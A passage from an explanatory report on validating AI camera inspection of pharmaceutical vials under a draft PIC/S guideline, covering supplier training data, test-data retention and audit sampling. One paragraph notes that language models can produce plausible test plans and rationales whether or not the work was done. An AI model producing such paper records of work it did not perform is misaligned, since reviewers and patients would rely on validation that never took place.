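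- **Survival of the records.** A third party holds copies, so that the plant can still answer an inspector if the supplier closes.

A supplier may refuse to hand over its training data, for example because it promised other customers confidentiality or because the data contain patient records. The draft asks for documentation of training but does not explicitly require the user to hold the training data. However, paragraph 7.4 requires manufacturers to retain the test data. If the only acceptance test is the supplier's and the supplier keeps the photographs, the plant cannot meet that requirement. Testing on the plant's own vials solves this problem and also measures performance on the plant's own line.

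Such a test measures how often the camera fails on the vials in the test, but gives few clues to where else it might fail. If the supplier never trained on amber glass, the plant may not find out until it starts using it. Instead of the training data itself, the plant can ask for a summary that gives the number of training vials by glass type, product, defect and site. An independent auditor could confirm the summary by inspecting the data at the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses that too, the plant can limit the camera to conditions it has tested itself and treat every new glass or product as untested.

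If the supplier withholds even the documentation, the plant has no good answer to paragraph 2.2 and should choose another supplier for a critical use. Adding a human reviewer does not remove the requirement. The camera could still sort vials for a laboratory study that does not affect which vials reach patients.

### Does documentation reward paperwork?

Critics object that reviewers grade the file instead of the product. A plant with a weak model and a skilled writer may pass when one with a better model fails for untidy records. Preparing the file also takes engineers away from finding faults, and it costs a small firm proportionally more. The Nimrod aircraft had a long safety case and still had a fatal hazard.

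AI makes the objection stronger because a language model can produce a test plan, a risk register and 20 plausible rationales in minutes, whether or not anyone did the work. The Michigan company had AI-written specifications and procedures but had not validated its process. A well-written document was already weak evidence that somebody had thought about the problem, and it is now weaker. A reviewer should therefore give almost no credit for prose and look for records that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as numbered vials and logs from systems outside the engineers' control.

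Defenders reply that reviewers can't check a plant's claims without records. If a plant reports that its camera caught 122 of 124 cracked vials but has kept neither the photographs nor the vials, a reviewer has to trust the report and can't tell whether it is accurate or hides a bad camera.

For the incident-rating tool that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, the complete set of approvals in the file gave false reassurance. But the reviewers could find the fault only because the company had stored the ratings themselves, not just a statement that staff check every output.

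Traceable records are necessary, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that many reviews stop there. The protection these records provide depends on how the auditor uses them. If an auditor checks 20 of 1,000 records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 88% when 10% of the records are false, but about 18% when only 1% are. The auditor will do better to choose the records that the top claim depends on, such as the results for vials that the camera barely caught, and compare them with the vials themselves.

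PIC/S lets manufacturers scale their documentation to the risk, so a model that sorts empty cartons needs less documentation than one that inspects injections. A plant can save more effort by having its software record versions, times and access automatically, so staff only have to write the parts that need judgement: why the threshold is high enough, what went wrong in the test, and which risks remain.
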